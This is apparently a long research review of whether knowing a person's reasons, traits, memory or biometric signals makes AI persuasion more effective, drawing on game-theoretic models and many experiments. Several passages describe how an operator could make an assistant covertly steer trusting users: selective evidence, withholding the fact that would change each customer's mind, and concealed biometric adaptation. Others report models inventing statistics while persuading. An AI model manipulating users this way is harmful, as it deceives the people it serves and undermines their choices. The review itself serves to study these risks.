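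An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor can get more convictions with one that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so three times in seven when the defendant is innocent. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent would get a "guilty" result. The judge knows that such a result is right only half the time, but that is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts 60 of the 100.

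The resident's numbers are the same. She gives a 30% chance that the shops would keep their trade. Suppose she votes for the ban once her support reaches 0.5. On her map, that happens when she puts the chance at 50%. The campaign could commission a study that always reports good news if the shops would keep their trade, and reports it three times in seven if they would not. Even if the campaign told her exactly how the study works, it would have a 60% chance of winning her vote.

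To design the study, the campaign needs to know how confident she must be before she would vote for the ban. If she needed to be at 60%, good news from this study would leave her at 50%, so it would never win her vote. The campaign would need a more accurate study, which would persuade her half the time. If 40% were enough, a less accurate study could persuade her 75% of the time. The campaign could use a belief map that recorded this threshold to work out how weak the study's evidence could be and still persuade her.

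Because the judge knows the plan, listening to the prosecutor doesn't leave her worse off. She reaches the right verdict for 70 of the 100 defendants, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone, so the prosecutor gets the whole benefit of the investigation. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if persuasion systematically harms people in real life, those people may not be fully rational.

### Whether it pays to ask

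Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider people with private information, but assume that they cannot share it before the persuader decides what to reveal. An assistant can ask for it. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2016) works out what a persuader gains by asking. In its model, a person chooses whether to act when the benefit is uncertain, and only she knows the smallest expected benefit for which she would act. The persuader announces in advance how the information it gives will depend on the minimum she reports, and she can lie about it.

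They prove that asking gains the persuader nothing if the person being persuaded has only two choices and the payoffs are linear, so that her decision depends only on the expected benefit. Each person would give whichever answer brought her the most useful information. The persuader could always have produced the resulting pattern of gains across people by giving everyone the same information. In this model, that pattern also determines the persuader's own payoff, so tailoring the information has no advantage.

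For example, suppose the ban's benefit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, residents' costs are spread evenly over the same range, and the campaign cares only about how many residents support the ban. If the campaign tells them nothing, residents expect a benefit of 0.5, so the half whose costs are below 0.5 support the ban.

Now suppose the campaign already knows each person's cost. It can leave the supporters alone and tailor what it tells each of the others. It tells someone with a cost of 0.7 only whether the benefit is above 0.4. There is a 60% chance that it is, and she would then expect an average benefit of 0.7, just enough for her to support the ban. With this method, the campaign can expect 75% support overall.

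But if the campaign has to ask for her cost, she has a reason to exaggerate it. If she claimed a cost of 0.85, she would learn whether the benefit is above 0.7, which is what she needs to know. Once everyone answers this way, the campaign can expect only 50% support whatever it reveals, no more than if it had said nothing. Sabien's debaters, who hid their true crux among other points, had a similar reason for keeping it private.

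This result depends on several assumptions, including that the person has only two choices, which is often untrue. Kolotilin and colleagues show that with three choices, asking can help the persuader even if people answer strategically. The persuader can offer someone useful information about one decision in return for accepting slightly slanted information about another. For example, the campaign could offer the resident a report that tells her accurately whether a weekend ban would be better than no ban, but exaggerates a little in favour of the full ban. She might knowingly choose this report because the accurate part helps her more than the slant harms her. Someone who cared less about the weekend ban would choose a different report, so the campaign could tell them apart by their choices. Asking can also help the persuader when there are only two choices but the payoffs are not linear.

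For an AI assistant, the most doubtful assumption is that the user knows the scheme. Little (2023), in an overview of formal models of persuasion, also limits the analysis to people who understand the speaker's strategy. The resident came to the assistant for help and, as far as she knows, an accurate answer will get her better advice, so she has no reason to exaggerate when she tells it what would change her mind. The campaign then knows her cost as surely as if it had known from the start, and can aim for 75% support instead of 50%.

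The campaign may be able to go further than the prosecutor could. The prosecutor's investigation had to be fairly accurate because the judge knew how it worked and would have ignored a worthless result. If the resident believes her assistant is neutral, the campaign can always show her towns where takings rose, regardless of the rest of the evidence. She would treat this as a fair summary and might change her vote on evidence she would have dismissed had she known how the assistant chose it. The limits that economists derive for rational, informed people therefore don't protect her.

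She could protect herself by behaving more like the people in the model and overstating how much it would take to convince her. But if the assistant was trying to help, it would then have a false map of what would change her mind. It might waste her time on evidence she didn't need, or tell her that her views were inconsistent when they were not.

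## How much does information about a person add to an AI's power to persuade?

In theory, the resident's map helps the campaign a good deal if the campaign can make only one argument, but the benefit disappears if it can make every argument. Experiments with real people mostly resemble the second case. In the largest of them, giving an AI information about the person made it more persuasive by only about half a point on a 100-point scale.

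Hackenburg and colleagues published that experiment in *Science* in December 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three studies between December 2024 and May 2025, UK adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. The studies involved 42,357 different people. The researchers count 76,977 participants because many people took part more than once.

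Participants rated a political statement and explained their view, and then most of them talked to a model instructed to persuade them of an assigned position. These conversations lasted nine minutes on average, with seven turns. The researchers measured how much attitudes shifted compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

### What the models knew about people

At random, some of the models also received information about the person they were talking to. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using it:

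| Method | What the AI received | Gain over the same kind of AI without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding it to the prompt | Starting attitude and written explanation | −0.06 to 0.62 points |
| Fine-tuning | The same, plus nine demographic and political items | 0.02 points |
| Reward model | The same, plus nine demographic and political items | 0.35 to 0.94 points |

Fine-tuning trained the model further on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. About half included the participant's details, so the model could learn how to use them. A second model, called a reward model, scored possible replies by how persuasive they were likely to be, and it could take the person's details into account.

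Across all methods and studies, personal information added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). The models moved people by 8.5 points without it, so the information made them about 5% more persuasive. All eleven separate estimates were below one point. If people like the resident started at 40, an AI without personal information would move them to 48.5 on average, and an AI with it would move them to about 48.9.

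The prompt method comes closest to using a belief map, and the researchers tested it three times. The gain was close to zero in the first two tests and 0.62 points in the third, which used only GPT-4o and covered hundreds of issues. The average gain across the three tests, with more weight on the more precise results, was about 0.4 points.

A full belief map might add more persuasive power. Neither this experiment nor those described below gave the AI a list of the person's cruxes. A written explanation may contain a crux without identifying it as one.

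The comparison is also limited because the AI without the information still talked with the person, and people arguing about politics tend to give their reasons. So the 0.43 points are the gain from having some information at the start that the AI could otherwise pick up during the conversation. An AI that never received the person's reasons might be less persuasive.

Personalization can only help if people respond differently to the same argument, and Hackenburg and colleagues take the small gain to suggest that they don't differ very much. If an argument that works on one resident usually works on her neighbours too, the campaign can find its best arguments once and use them on everyone.

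### What made more difference

Several other changes had larger effects on persuasion than personal information did:

| Change | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the AI information about the person | +0.43 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | +2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (commercial models) | +0.63 |
| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | +2.29 |
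| Telling the AI to draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | +2.94 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 |
| Training a model with ten times the computing power (estimated from the trend) | +1.59 |

The researchers built the reward model by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a person's view would move, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the person saw only the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in that study, from 5.9 points to 9.0, about the same as GPT-4o. Models of this size can run on a laptop, so a campaign could do the same without going through an AI company or its safeguards.

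The reward model may also have personalized the conversation in a way the experiment did not count as personalization. It scored each reply using everything the person had said, so once the resident had mentioned shops, it could give a higher score to a reply about them without any stored record. It is unclear how much of the gain came from this. The reward model also led the open models to make about one more factual claim per conversation, which could explain part of the gain.

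Factual claims seem to matter a lot. Each conversation used one of eight strategies, chosen at random, and the most successful was to present plenty of facts and evidence. This moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Telling stories made no difference on average, and appealing to the person's moral values did slightly worse than the basic instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim went with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The strategies also differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, but the same pattern appeared when the researchers compared models and training methods.

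When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. An AI that makes this many claims will probably address the resident's crux without knowing what it is, which may be why personal information added so little. If so, personal information should help less when the AI uses more facts, but the published results don't test this.

Deep canvassing, the strategy closest to belief elicitation, was the least persuasive. Its prompt told the AI to draw out and listen to the person's views before giving any arguments, a technique human campaigners use. In the third study, it was 3.5 points less persuasive than the basic instruction. The AI made 2.4 checkable claims per conversation with this strategy, compared with 21.8 when told to use facts. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may also find an AI less empathetic than a human canvasser.

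That result is less discouraging for a persuader who already has the answers than for one who still has to ask. Conversations could have at most ten turns, so each turn the AI used for questions left one fewer for arguments. An assistant that saved the resident's reasons in March can begin with its arguments in June. The experiment can't show how such an assistant would do, because its participants had not discussed the issue with the AI before.

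Greater persuasiveness often came with lower accuracy. The researchers used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims and found that 81% were accurate. The model's ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate with the other strategies, but 62% were when it was told to use facts. The reward model lowered the accuracy of the open models by about two percentage points.

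The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps models make false claims because they run short of true ones when they have to produce 25 facts in nine minutes. The most persuasive combinations of model, training, strategy and personal information moved people by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed with the assigned position. In these combinations, 30% of the models' claims were inaccurate.

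In the first study, GPT-4o moved people by 8.8 points in one set of conversations and 9.0 in another, and 3.2 and 3.8 points of this remained a month later. The effect of the 200-word message fell from 6.1 points to 3.0 over the same period, leaving the conversations with almost no advantage. If the gain from personal information fades at the same rate as the rest, less than 0.2 points of it would remain after a month.

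### Why other studies report larger effects

The best-known figure in favour of personalization is an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuading someone, reported in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). Participants debated either another person or GPT-4, and in some of the debates the opponent knew the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

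*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) incorrectly presents this figure as the advantage over a persuader without personal data, and on that basis personalizes every persuasive text in its own experiment. Salvi and colleagues were comparing GPT-4 with human debaters. The figure also sounds larger than it is because it refers to odds. An 81.2% increase in the odds raises an even chance to about 64%. This agrees with the summary in *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) that GPT-4 with personal data did better than its human counterpart in roughly two-thirds of trials.

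Measuring what the personal data added requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) reports that GPT-4 without personal data was also more persuasive than humans, although that difference was not statistically significant. So some of the 81.2% probably reflects GPT-4's general ability to argue. The fact that only one result was significant does not show that the data made the difference, because the two results could be quite close, with one just above the threshold and the other just below.

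The experiment by Timm and colleagues also makes it hard to isolate the effect of personal information. They recruited 33 people and gave GPT-4o-mini their age, gender, profession, education, country and personality scores. The most elaborate version of the system combined this information with made-up statistics and used three copies of the model to plan each reply together. This version had a 51% chance of moving someone towards its side, compared with 32% for a short text by a human. But it differed from the text in at least four ways: it was an AI, it held a conversation, it could invent statistics, and it had information about the person. A later review of the evidence lists the study among those that found no benefit from personalization itself.

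Meguellati and colleagues compared adverts that an AI and human experts had tailored to people's personalities. The 400 participants chose the AI's adverts 51.1% of the time. This shows that the AI was about as good as the experts at writing personalized adverts, but not whether personalizing them helped, since all the adverts were personalized.

Matz and colleagues made a more useful comparison in *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale* (2024). In four studies, ChatGPT wrote messages about consumer products, politics and health to match people's psychological profiles, such as their personality or political ideology, and these did better than messages that were not personalized. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that people found the matched messages more persuasive and were willing to pay or donate more after reading them.

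However, people can find a message persuasive without being persuaded by it. The resident might think a message about independent shops was very well put and still vote against the ban. An experiment that relies on ratings of persuasiveness can therefore find a large benefit where one that measures attitudes finds a small one.

In the same year, Hackenburg and Margetts reported in *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models* that GPT-4's political messages were equally persuasive whether or not it had information about the reader. In another political study, Argyle and colleagues found that personalized messages were only modestly more persuasive than a well-written general one. Personalization will look more effective when it is compared with a weak general message.

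These were early studies, most of them with models from the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generations, and much of their disagreement could come from their sample sizes. The *Levers* study used about 25,000 conversations with GPT-4o to measure the effect of personal information to within 0.4 points either way. With 1,000 such conversations, the margin would have been about 2 points. A study of that size would usually miss a gain of half a point, and any statistically significant gain it found would have to be large. If journals publish large gains more readily than null results, the literature will make personalization look more effective than it is.

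Literature reviews can't yet settle how much personal information adds to an AI's power to persuade. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalization, and most of the studies it reviewed tested a single message instead of a conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the most advanced models in earlier conversational trials were GPT-4.5 and Grok-3-beta, which are now well behind the best models. A more capable model might make better use of information about a person, or it might argue so well that the information adds little.

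### When the information is wrong

Personal information can also make a message less effective. In two experiments reported in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed each participant six social media posts asking for donations to cancer research charities. GPT-4.5 had written half the posts and humans the other half. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

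The researchers sorted participants into 24 groups by age, gender, religiousness and whether they leaned left or right. Each participant saw some general posts, some for people in their own group, and some for people unlike them. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see some posts meant for young, left-leaning women who weren't religious.

In the first experiment, with 658 people, the posts for the wrong group raised the least money, and the posts for the right group did no better than the general ones. In the second, with 642 people, posts for the right group received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for general posts and 11.0% for posts for the wrong group. The gain from personalization was statistically significant but came to only about a quarter of a cent per post.

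Participants also rated how persuasive each post was, and in both experiments they rated the AI's personalized posts no higher than its general ones. In the second experiment, its personalized posts scored 4.93 out of 7 and its general posts 4.94, while its posts personalized for the wrong group scored 4.55. People therefore seem to notice when an AI-written post is meant for someone else. Mistaken personalization did not lower the ratings of the human-written posts, perhaps because the human writers adapted less to their audience.

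An outdated belief map could cause the same trouble. If the resident's brother has closed his café since she last mentioned it, an appeal to save it could be worse than a general one. Unlike a post, an AI in conversation could recover from such a mistake, since she would probably correct the AI and it could then change the subject. Caffier and colleagues also used broad groups, and a message based on what she had said should go wrong less often than one based on guesses from her age and religion.

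### Reading the body

An AI may soon have information that people never chose to give it. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a virtual-reality headset that measures heart rate and pupil size. Each of 24 participants picked four everyday topics they had a clear opinion on, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against those opinions in spoken conversations of six to eight minutes.

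In half of the conversations, the model received figures for how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied while they replied. It was instructed to infer the person's state from these figures and adapt its tone without mentioning this. Participants learned of this only halfway through the session.

Before participants knew whether the chatbot had access to the signals, they rated its persuasiveness at an average of 2.3 out of 7 without access and 3.8 with it. Over the whole session, the signals were associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's side on a seven-point scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, that would be about 9.5 points, more than twenty times the gain from personal information in the *Levers* study. People moved towards the chatbot's view in 53% of conversations with the signals and 26% of those without.

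The experiment had only 24 participants, and the confidence interval runs from about 1 to 18 points on the larger scale, so the true effect could be much smaller than the estimate. The experiment also can't show that the model understood anyone's feelings, because the researchers always provided the signals and the instruction to adapt together. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in almost every reply when the model had both, in 15% when it had only the instruction, and in 3% when it had only the signals. So the signals did change what the model said, but random numbers might have made its replies just as persuasive. Wei and colleagues could test this by giving the model another person's heartbeat data.

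A simpler explanation is that the chatbot may have been more persuasive with the signals on because it made statements where it would otherwise have asked questions. In their transcripts, 68% of its replies contained a question mark with the signals on, compared with 92% with them off. This explanation would fit the poor performance of deep canvassing in the *Levers* study, although many of the chatbot's questions were rhetorical.

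After the researchers told participants about the signals, the difference in persuasiveness ratings shrank from 1.4 points to 0.3, but the effect on their opinions did not clearly shrink. Participants always learned about the signals at the same point in the session, so tiredness or familiarity could also explain the lower ratings. One participant said they still couldn't tell what the chatbot was doing with the signals.

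### Remembering earlier conversations

All of these experiments collected their information shortly before or during the persuasion, whereas an assistant with a memory can collect it over weeks. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer to this by having 992 people talk to an AI about their personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version of the AI started afresh each day, one had summaries of the earlier conversations, and one had a profile based on a long survey. No version had a conclusion to argue for, so the study measured how much people relied on the AI and what they told it, not whether it could steer them.

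Personalization had little effect on most of what the researchers measured. Over the course of the study, people felt closer to the AI and found it more useful, by about the same amount in all three groups. On the first day, people said they were less inclined to take advice from either personalized version. The version with memory had no earlier conversations to draw on yet, so its instructions to personalize may alone have caused this reluctance.

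After the last conversation, participants had to think of unusual uses for a household object, and the AI offered suggestions, some of them impossible. Participants whose AI had a memory accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than those whose AI had none, but they accepted slightly more of the plausible ones (p = 0.027). The researchers had not planned this comparison and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so the difference may be due to chance.

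People in all three groups revealed more about themselves each day, and the increase was faster when the AI remembered earlier conversations. By the researchers' count, people whose AI had memory made an average of 3.3 personal disclosures, compared with 3.0 for those whose AI did not, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Yet when asked how much they had shared, the groups gave similar answers. An assistant with memory might therefore build a fuller record of a user's views without the user noticing that they had told it more.

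It is still unknown whether an assistant could use its saved conversations with a user to persuade her. Researchers could test this directly by having an assistant argue for a given conclusion with people who have used it for months, and letting it read the saved conversations for only half of those people.

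## Can an AI find out a person's reasons and use them?

The closest existing test of how much a belief map helps a persuader is a game called MindGames. In some games the persuader can see what the other player knows and wants, and in others it has to ask. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used the game to compare human persuaders with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Without the map, o3 almost never won against a strictly rational program, but it often won against people, even though it asked them very few questions.

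### A game about what to leave out

A persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three things, such as a school's budget, its pupils' choice of food and animal welfare, so there are nine facts to know. The persuader knows all nine and the target knows only five. The target likes, dislikes or doesn't care about each of the three things, and should choose whichever proposal seems best given what it knows.

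The following game fits these rules. The target likes all three things, the persuader wants proposal A, and an asterisk marks each fact the target doesn't know at the start. A proposal scores a point for each thing it raises and loses one for each thing it lowers.

| Proposal | Animal welfare | Pupils' choice | Budget | Score at the start | Score after two facts | Score after all facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
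| A | Rises* | No change | No change | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Rises* | Rises* | No change | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | No change | Falls* | Rises | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target first prefers C. If the persuader says only that A is good for animals, A and C tie, and a rational target keeps its first choice. If the persuader adds that C would reduce pupils' choice, the target switches to A. But if the persuader also describes the benefits of B, the target chooses B. To win, the persuader must reveal two particular facts and withhold two others.

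This is steering, and the campaign faced the same problem with the weekend-only car ban.

Talking more doesn't solve it. If a persuader picks n facts at random, with repeats allowed, its chance of winning is:

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance of then including both useful ones. The result peaks at 7.5% with six picks and falls below 1% with twenty. Presenting as many facts as possible worked best in the *Levers* study but would work very badly here.

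### Playing against a rational program

In the first experiment, the target was a program with scripted replies. It truthfully answered questions about its knowledge and values but gave no information unless asked, and only facts about the proposals could change its choice. When o3 could see the target's knowledge and values, it won 65% of games, but when it had to ask, it won 6%, no better than chance. The 124 human persuaders won 22% of games when they could see this information and 29% when they had to ask, which is not a significant difference.

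o3 did ask this target questions, 4.7 per game on average compared with 6.1 for people. But it also disclosed 5.3 facts per game, about twice as many as people did, and it sometimes disclosed them too early. In one game about AI policy, o3 opened with four facts, including that its proposal would speed up AI development and raise public trust. It only asked how the target felt about these things in its fourth message, and the target turned out to dislike both. By then o3 had given it two good reasons to reject the proposal. A human persuader in another game first asked which proposal the target preferred and what it liked, and won with the fourth message.

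Moore and colleagues take o3's failure as a sign that it lacks "planning theory of mind", the ability to plan how to change someone's behaviour by understanding how their beliefs and desires cause it. They also mention more ordinary explanations, such as poor planning over several steps or a bad match between o3 and such an unhelpful partner.

Their earlier paper, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), partly supports the ordinary explanations. It tested o1-preview, an older OpenAI reasoning model, which won about 20% of games when it had to ask. Suggesting that it could ask about the target's preferences didn't help. Showing it an example of a successful game raised its success rate to 60%, and making it choose at each turn between asking and disclosing raised the rate to 80%, about the same as when it could see the answers.

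There were only 20 games of each variant, but the differences are large. The format reminded the model to ask questions, but the model would not have reached 80% if it couldn't use the answers. With the same format, models without this kind of reasoning training asked more questions but won no more often.

The 6% is therefore from o3 when left to itself. An operator could instead have the assistant ask a fixed list of questions and start arguing once it has the answers. Nobody has reported trying this with o3.

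### Playing against people

In the second experiment, people took over the role of the target. Moore and colleagues assigned them likes and dislikes and paid them a dollar for each game in which they chose the best proposal for those values. These bonuses averaged nine cents, which suggests that few targets chose the best proposal. In the third experiment, a new group of people filled in a survey about the topics and then chose proposals based on their own values. Persuaders who had the map could see some of the target's survey answers.

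| Target | Persuader | Won when it had to ask | Won when it could see the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Rational program | Human | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with assigned values | Human | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | Human | 37% | 54% |

Without the map, o3 did far better against people than against the program, even though it averaged only 0.4 questions per game in the second experiment and 0.6 in the third. Oddly, it asked more when the map already showed it the answers (2.2 and 1.1). Human persuaders also asked people far fewer questions than they had asked the program, between 1.3 and 1.6 per game.

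To see why people were easier to persuade than the rational program, Moore and colleagues worked out what the program would have chosen after the same conversations. In the second experiment, o3 persuaded 51% of people when it had to ask, but what it told them would have persuaded the program in only 2% of games.

People made the same choice as the program 61% of the time. In another 20% of games they chose a different proposal that looked just as good, perhaps because they lost nothing by agreeing with the persuader. In the remaining 19% their choice was better for them than the program's, so they were not simply making mistakes that the program would have avoided. People also volunteer information. For example, a target who asks which option is best for the environment tells the persuader what she cares about.

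In every experiment, o3 disclosed more facts than human persuaders did, and Moore and colleagues suggest that it also succeeded by flooding conversations with information. Their further analysis provides little support for this explanation. Within the second and third experiments, the number of different facts a persuader disclosed did not predict success, and in the second, longer messages were associated with less success.

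Invented details may have mattered more. In a game about ocean energy, o3 knew only whether each proposal would raise or lower things like the health of marine ecosystems. Yet it told a target that 2% of revenue from the project it was promoting would pay for restoring kelp beds and coral, and that the project would kill less than 0.01% of local fish and bird stocks a year. When the target asked whether the project was completely harmless, o3 gave more such figures, and the target chose it. The rational program would have ignored all these figures. The published results don't show how often o3 invented details or whether they changed targets' choices.

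### How much the map helped against people

Seeing the answers raised o3's success rate by 15 percentage points in the second experiment, but this gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.257). In the third experiment, the gain was 51 points and statistically significant (p = 0.005), though the comparison was between only 23 games and 18.

There were so few games because Moore and colleagues excluded every game in which the target, before any conversation, had not chosen the option that best fitted their values. In the third experiment, this removed 125 of o3's 166 games. In the remaining games, seeing the answers multiplied o3's odds of winning by about 22. With all 166 games included, the estimate falls to about 1.8, which would raise a 43% success rate to 58%, and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.127). With or without the excluded games, o3 was more persuasive than people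 when both could see the answers.

After the exclusions, the only games left were those in which the target's survey answers had correctly predicted their first choice, so o3 was working from a map already known to be right about that choice. A map that gets the first choice wrong should be less useful. The smaller effect in the full set of games fits this, although the numbers are too small to be sure.

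A map based on three survey ratings of what someone likes is evidently a poor guide to which policy they will choose. Across all persuaders in the third experiment, the target's first choice matched their survey answers in only 39% of games, compared with about a third for random guessing among the three proposals. Some of the mismatch was probably due to carelessness or confusion, because even people with assigned values on their screen picked the matching proposal only half the time.

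### Whether newer models would ask

o3 is now an old model, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of MindGames with a newer one. The nearest test comes from Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, who gave six models the task of producing particular beliefs in simulated characters without talking to them. A model could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms. To make Sally believe that a coffee machine was still in the kitchen, for example, it could let her see it there, send her out, and then move it.

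GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to do better than the 40 human participants. The other models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. All the models and the human participants were better at producing true beliefs than false ones. False beliefs are harder to produce because the model has to control what a character doesn't see. MindGames is difficult for the same reason.

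This suggests that models have become better at planning what someone will learn, but it doesn't show that they have become better at asking questions, because the model controls everything in this world and the characters have no hidden values to discover. A model that does this kind of planning well may still start arguing with the resident before it knows what she wants.

### Conversations that begin with a person's own reasons

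MindGames uses artificial proposals and very simple values, whereas the best-known experiments with people's real reasons are about conspiracy theories. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they thought supported it. An AI summarized the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then received the rating and the participant's full written explanation, and tried to change their mind in three rounds of conversation. A comparison group talked to the AI about something unrelated.

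So the AI began with most of a belief map. The original paper reported that the conversations lowered confidence in the theory by 16.8 points in one study and 12.3 in another, compared with the unrelated chat. The effect had not faded two months later.

These exact figures are out of date. *Science*, which published the paper, issued an expression of concern in June 2026. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues' corrected data, released that September, cover 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second. They still report that the conversations reduced belief by about 20%.

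Other evidence suggests that the effect is real. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced it in two experiments. The ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, found a similar effect when Claude 3.5 Sonnet discussed antisemitic conspiracy theories with 1,224 people. The method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

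The 2024 study can't show whether the AI needed the participants' reasons to change their minds. Costello and colleagues expected that it would, because people who believe the same theory often rely on different evidence. For example, someone might doubt the moon landings because the flag seems to wave in the film, and a standard rebuttal about moon rocks would not address that doubt. But the comparison group heard no arguments about their theory, so the effect could come from tailoring the evidence, from the evidence itself, or from both.

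*Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 participants, tested what caused the effect by varying the conversation in eight ways. The effect persisted when the AI kept its answers short, when participants knew that it aimed to change their minds, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. It disappeared only when the AI had to persuade people without giving any counterevidence. This strongly suggests that evidence is necessary. The abstract doesn't list a variation in which the AI had good evidence but hadn't read the participant's reasons.

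The same gap appears in *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026), a study of Republicans who believed that fraud had tainted the 2020 US election. The study compared several versions of an AI arguing against this belief. Every version received the participant's claim, their confidence in it and their written reasons. One version could use this information to argue with evidence. Another had instructions not to use counterevidence or reasoned argument, so it could do little more than insist that the claim was false.

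In the second experiment, the version with evidence lowered participants' confidence in their own claim by 4.4 points compared with a chat about cats and dogs. The version without evidence left it almost unchanged. The two versions did not clearly differ on the broader question of whether fraud had changed the election result, though they did in the first experiment. The comparison is imperfect because the version without evidence ran on GPT-4o and the other on GPT-4 Turbo.

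The first experiment also tested whether knowing a participant's values as well as their reasons made the AI more persuasive. One version received a summary of both, with instructions to fit its arguments to the participant's values without letting them notice. Compared with the version without evidence, it lowered confidence in the participant's claim by 2.2 points, while the version that knew only their reasons lowered it by 4.1. The abstract of *Dialogues on Democracy* reports no significant difference between the two tailored versions, so knowing people's values apparently added nothing, and may even have led the AI to focus less on the evidence.

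Together, the experiments on conspiracy theories and election fraud leave half of the necessary comparison empty:

| | AI gives evidence | AI gives no evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI has the person's reasons | Belief falls | Little or no change |
| AI lacks the person's reasons | Not tested | Not tested |

The important missing case is on the lower left, where an AI gives the best general evidence without having read anyone's reasons. If that AI did nearly as well, the map would add little in these conversations. The *Levers* study made roughly this comparison for ordinary political issues and found a gain of about half a point. The gain may well be larger for conspiracy theories, where a believer's evidence can be obscure and an AI might never guess it.

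### When a map helps

In these debunking conversations, the AI had no reason to withhold good evidence, because more evidence against the theory could only help. Without the map, the AI could at worst waste time on points the person didn't care about. In MindGames, a persuader without the map can talk the target into the wrong proposal. The map is therefore most useful when the persuader has to choose which true facts to withhold from each person.

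This is common when people ask an assistant to compare things. Suppose a company that sells one of three health insurance plans runs the assistant. One customer cares most about cost and would choose a rival's plan if she heard its price. Another wants a particular hospital and would choose the other rival's plan if he heard which hospitals it covered. An assistant that knows what each of them wants can tell her about hospitals and him about prices, leaving out the fact that would change each customer's mind, and both might think it had been frank.

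The company also wouldn't need an assistant that is good at getting people to explain their reasons. o3 played best when someone gave it the answers, and users often do the same. The customer may explain what she wants in her first message, and an assistant with saved notes may know before she starts. An assistant's tendency to argue before asking therefore protects new users more than regular ones.

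The company would still need an accurate map. If the assistant has wrongly recorded that she cares most about price, it will hide the rival's price, which wouldn't have changed her mind, and may tell her about the hospital, which would.

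## Do the effects found in experiments carry over to everyday use?

Most people in these experiments agreed, usually for pay, to discuss a topic that the researchers had chosen. Under those conditions, AI now persuades better than the best human persuaders researchers have recruited. But when a chatbot covertly argued with its users for eight weeks, their views hardly changed.

### Competing with expert persuaders

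Hackenburg and colleagues, a team that included researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, had several groups compete with AI, including the debaters who moved people by 8.3 points. Their four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policy stances with a persuader by text for about 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. The researchers instructed the AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to provide a lot of information, the strategy that had worked best in the *Levers* study.

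The human experts had several advantages. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They still lost, as did everyone else:

| Human persuaders | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
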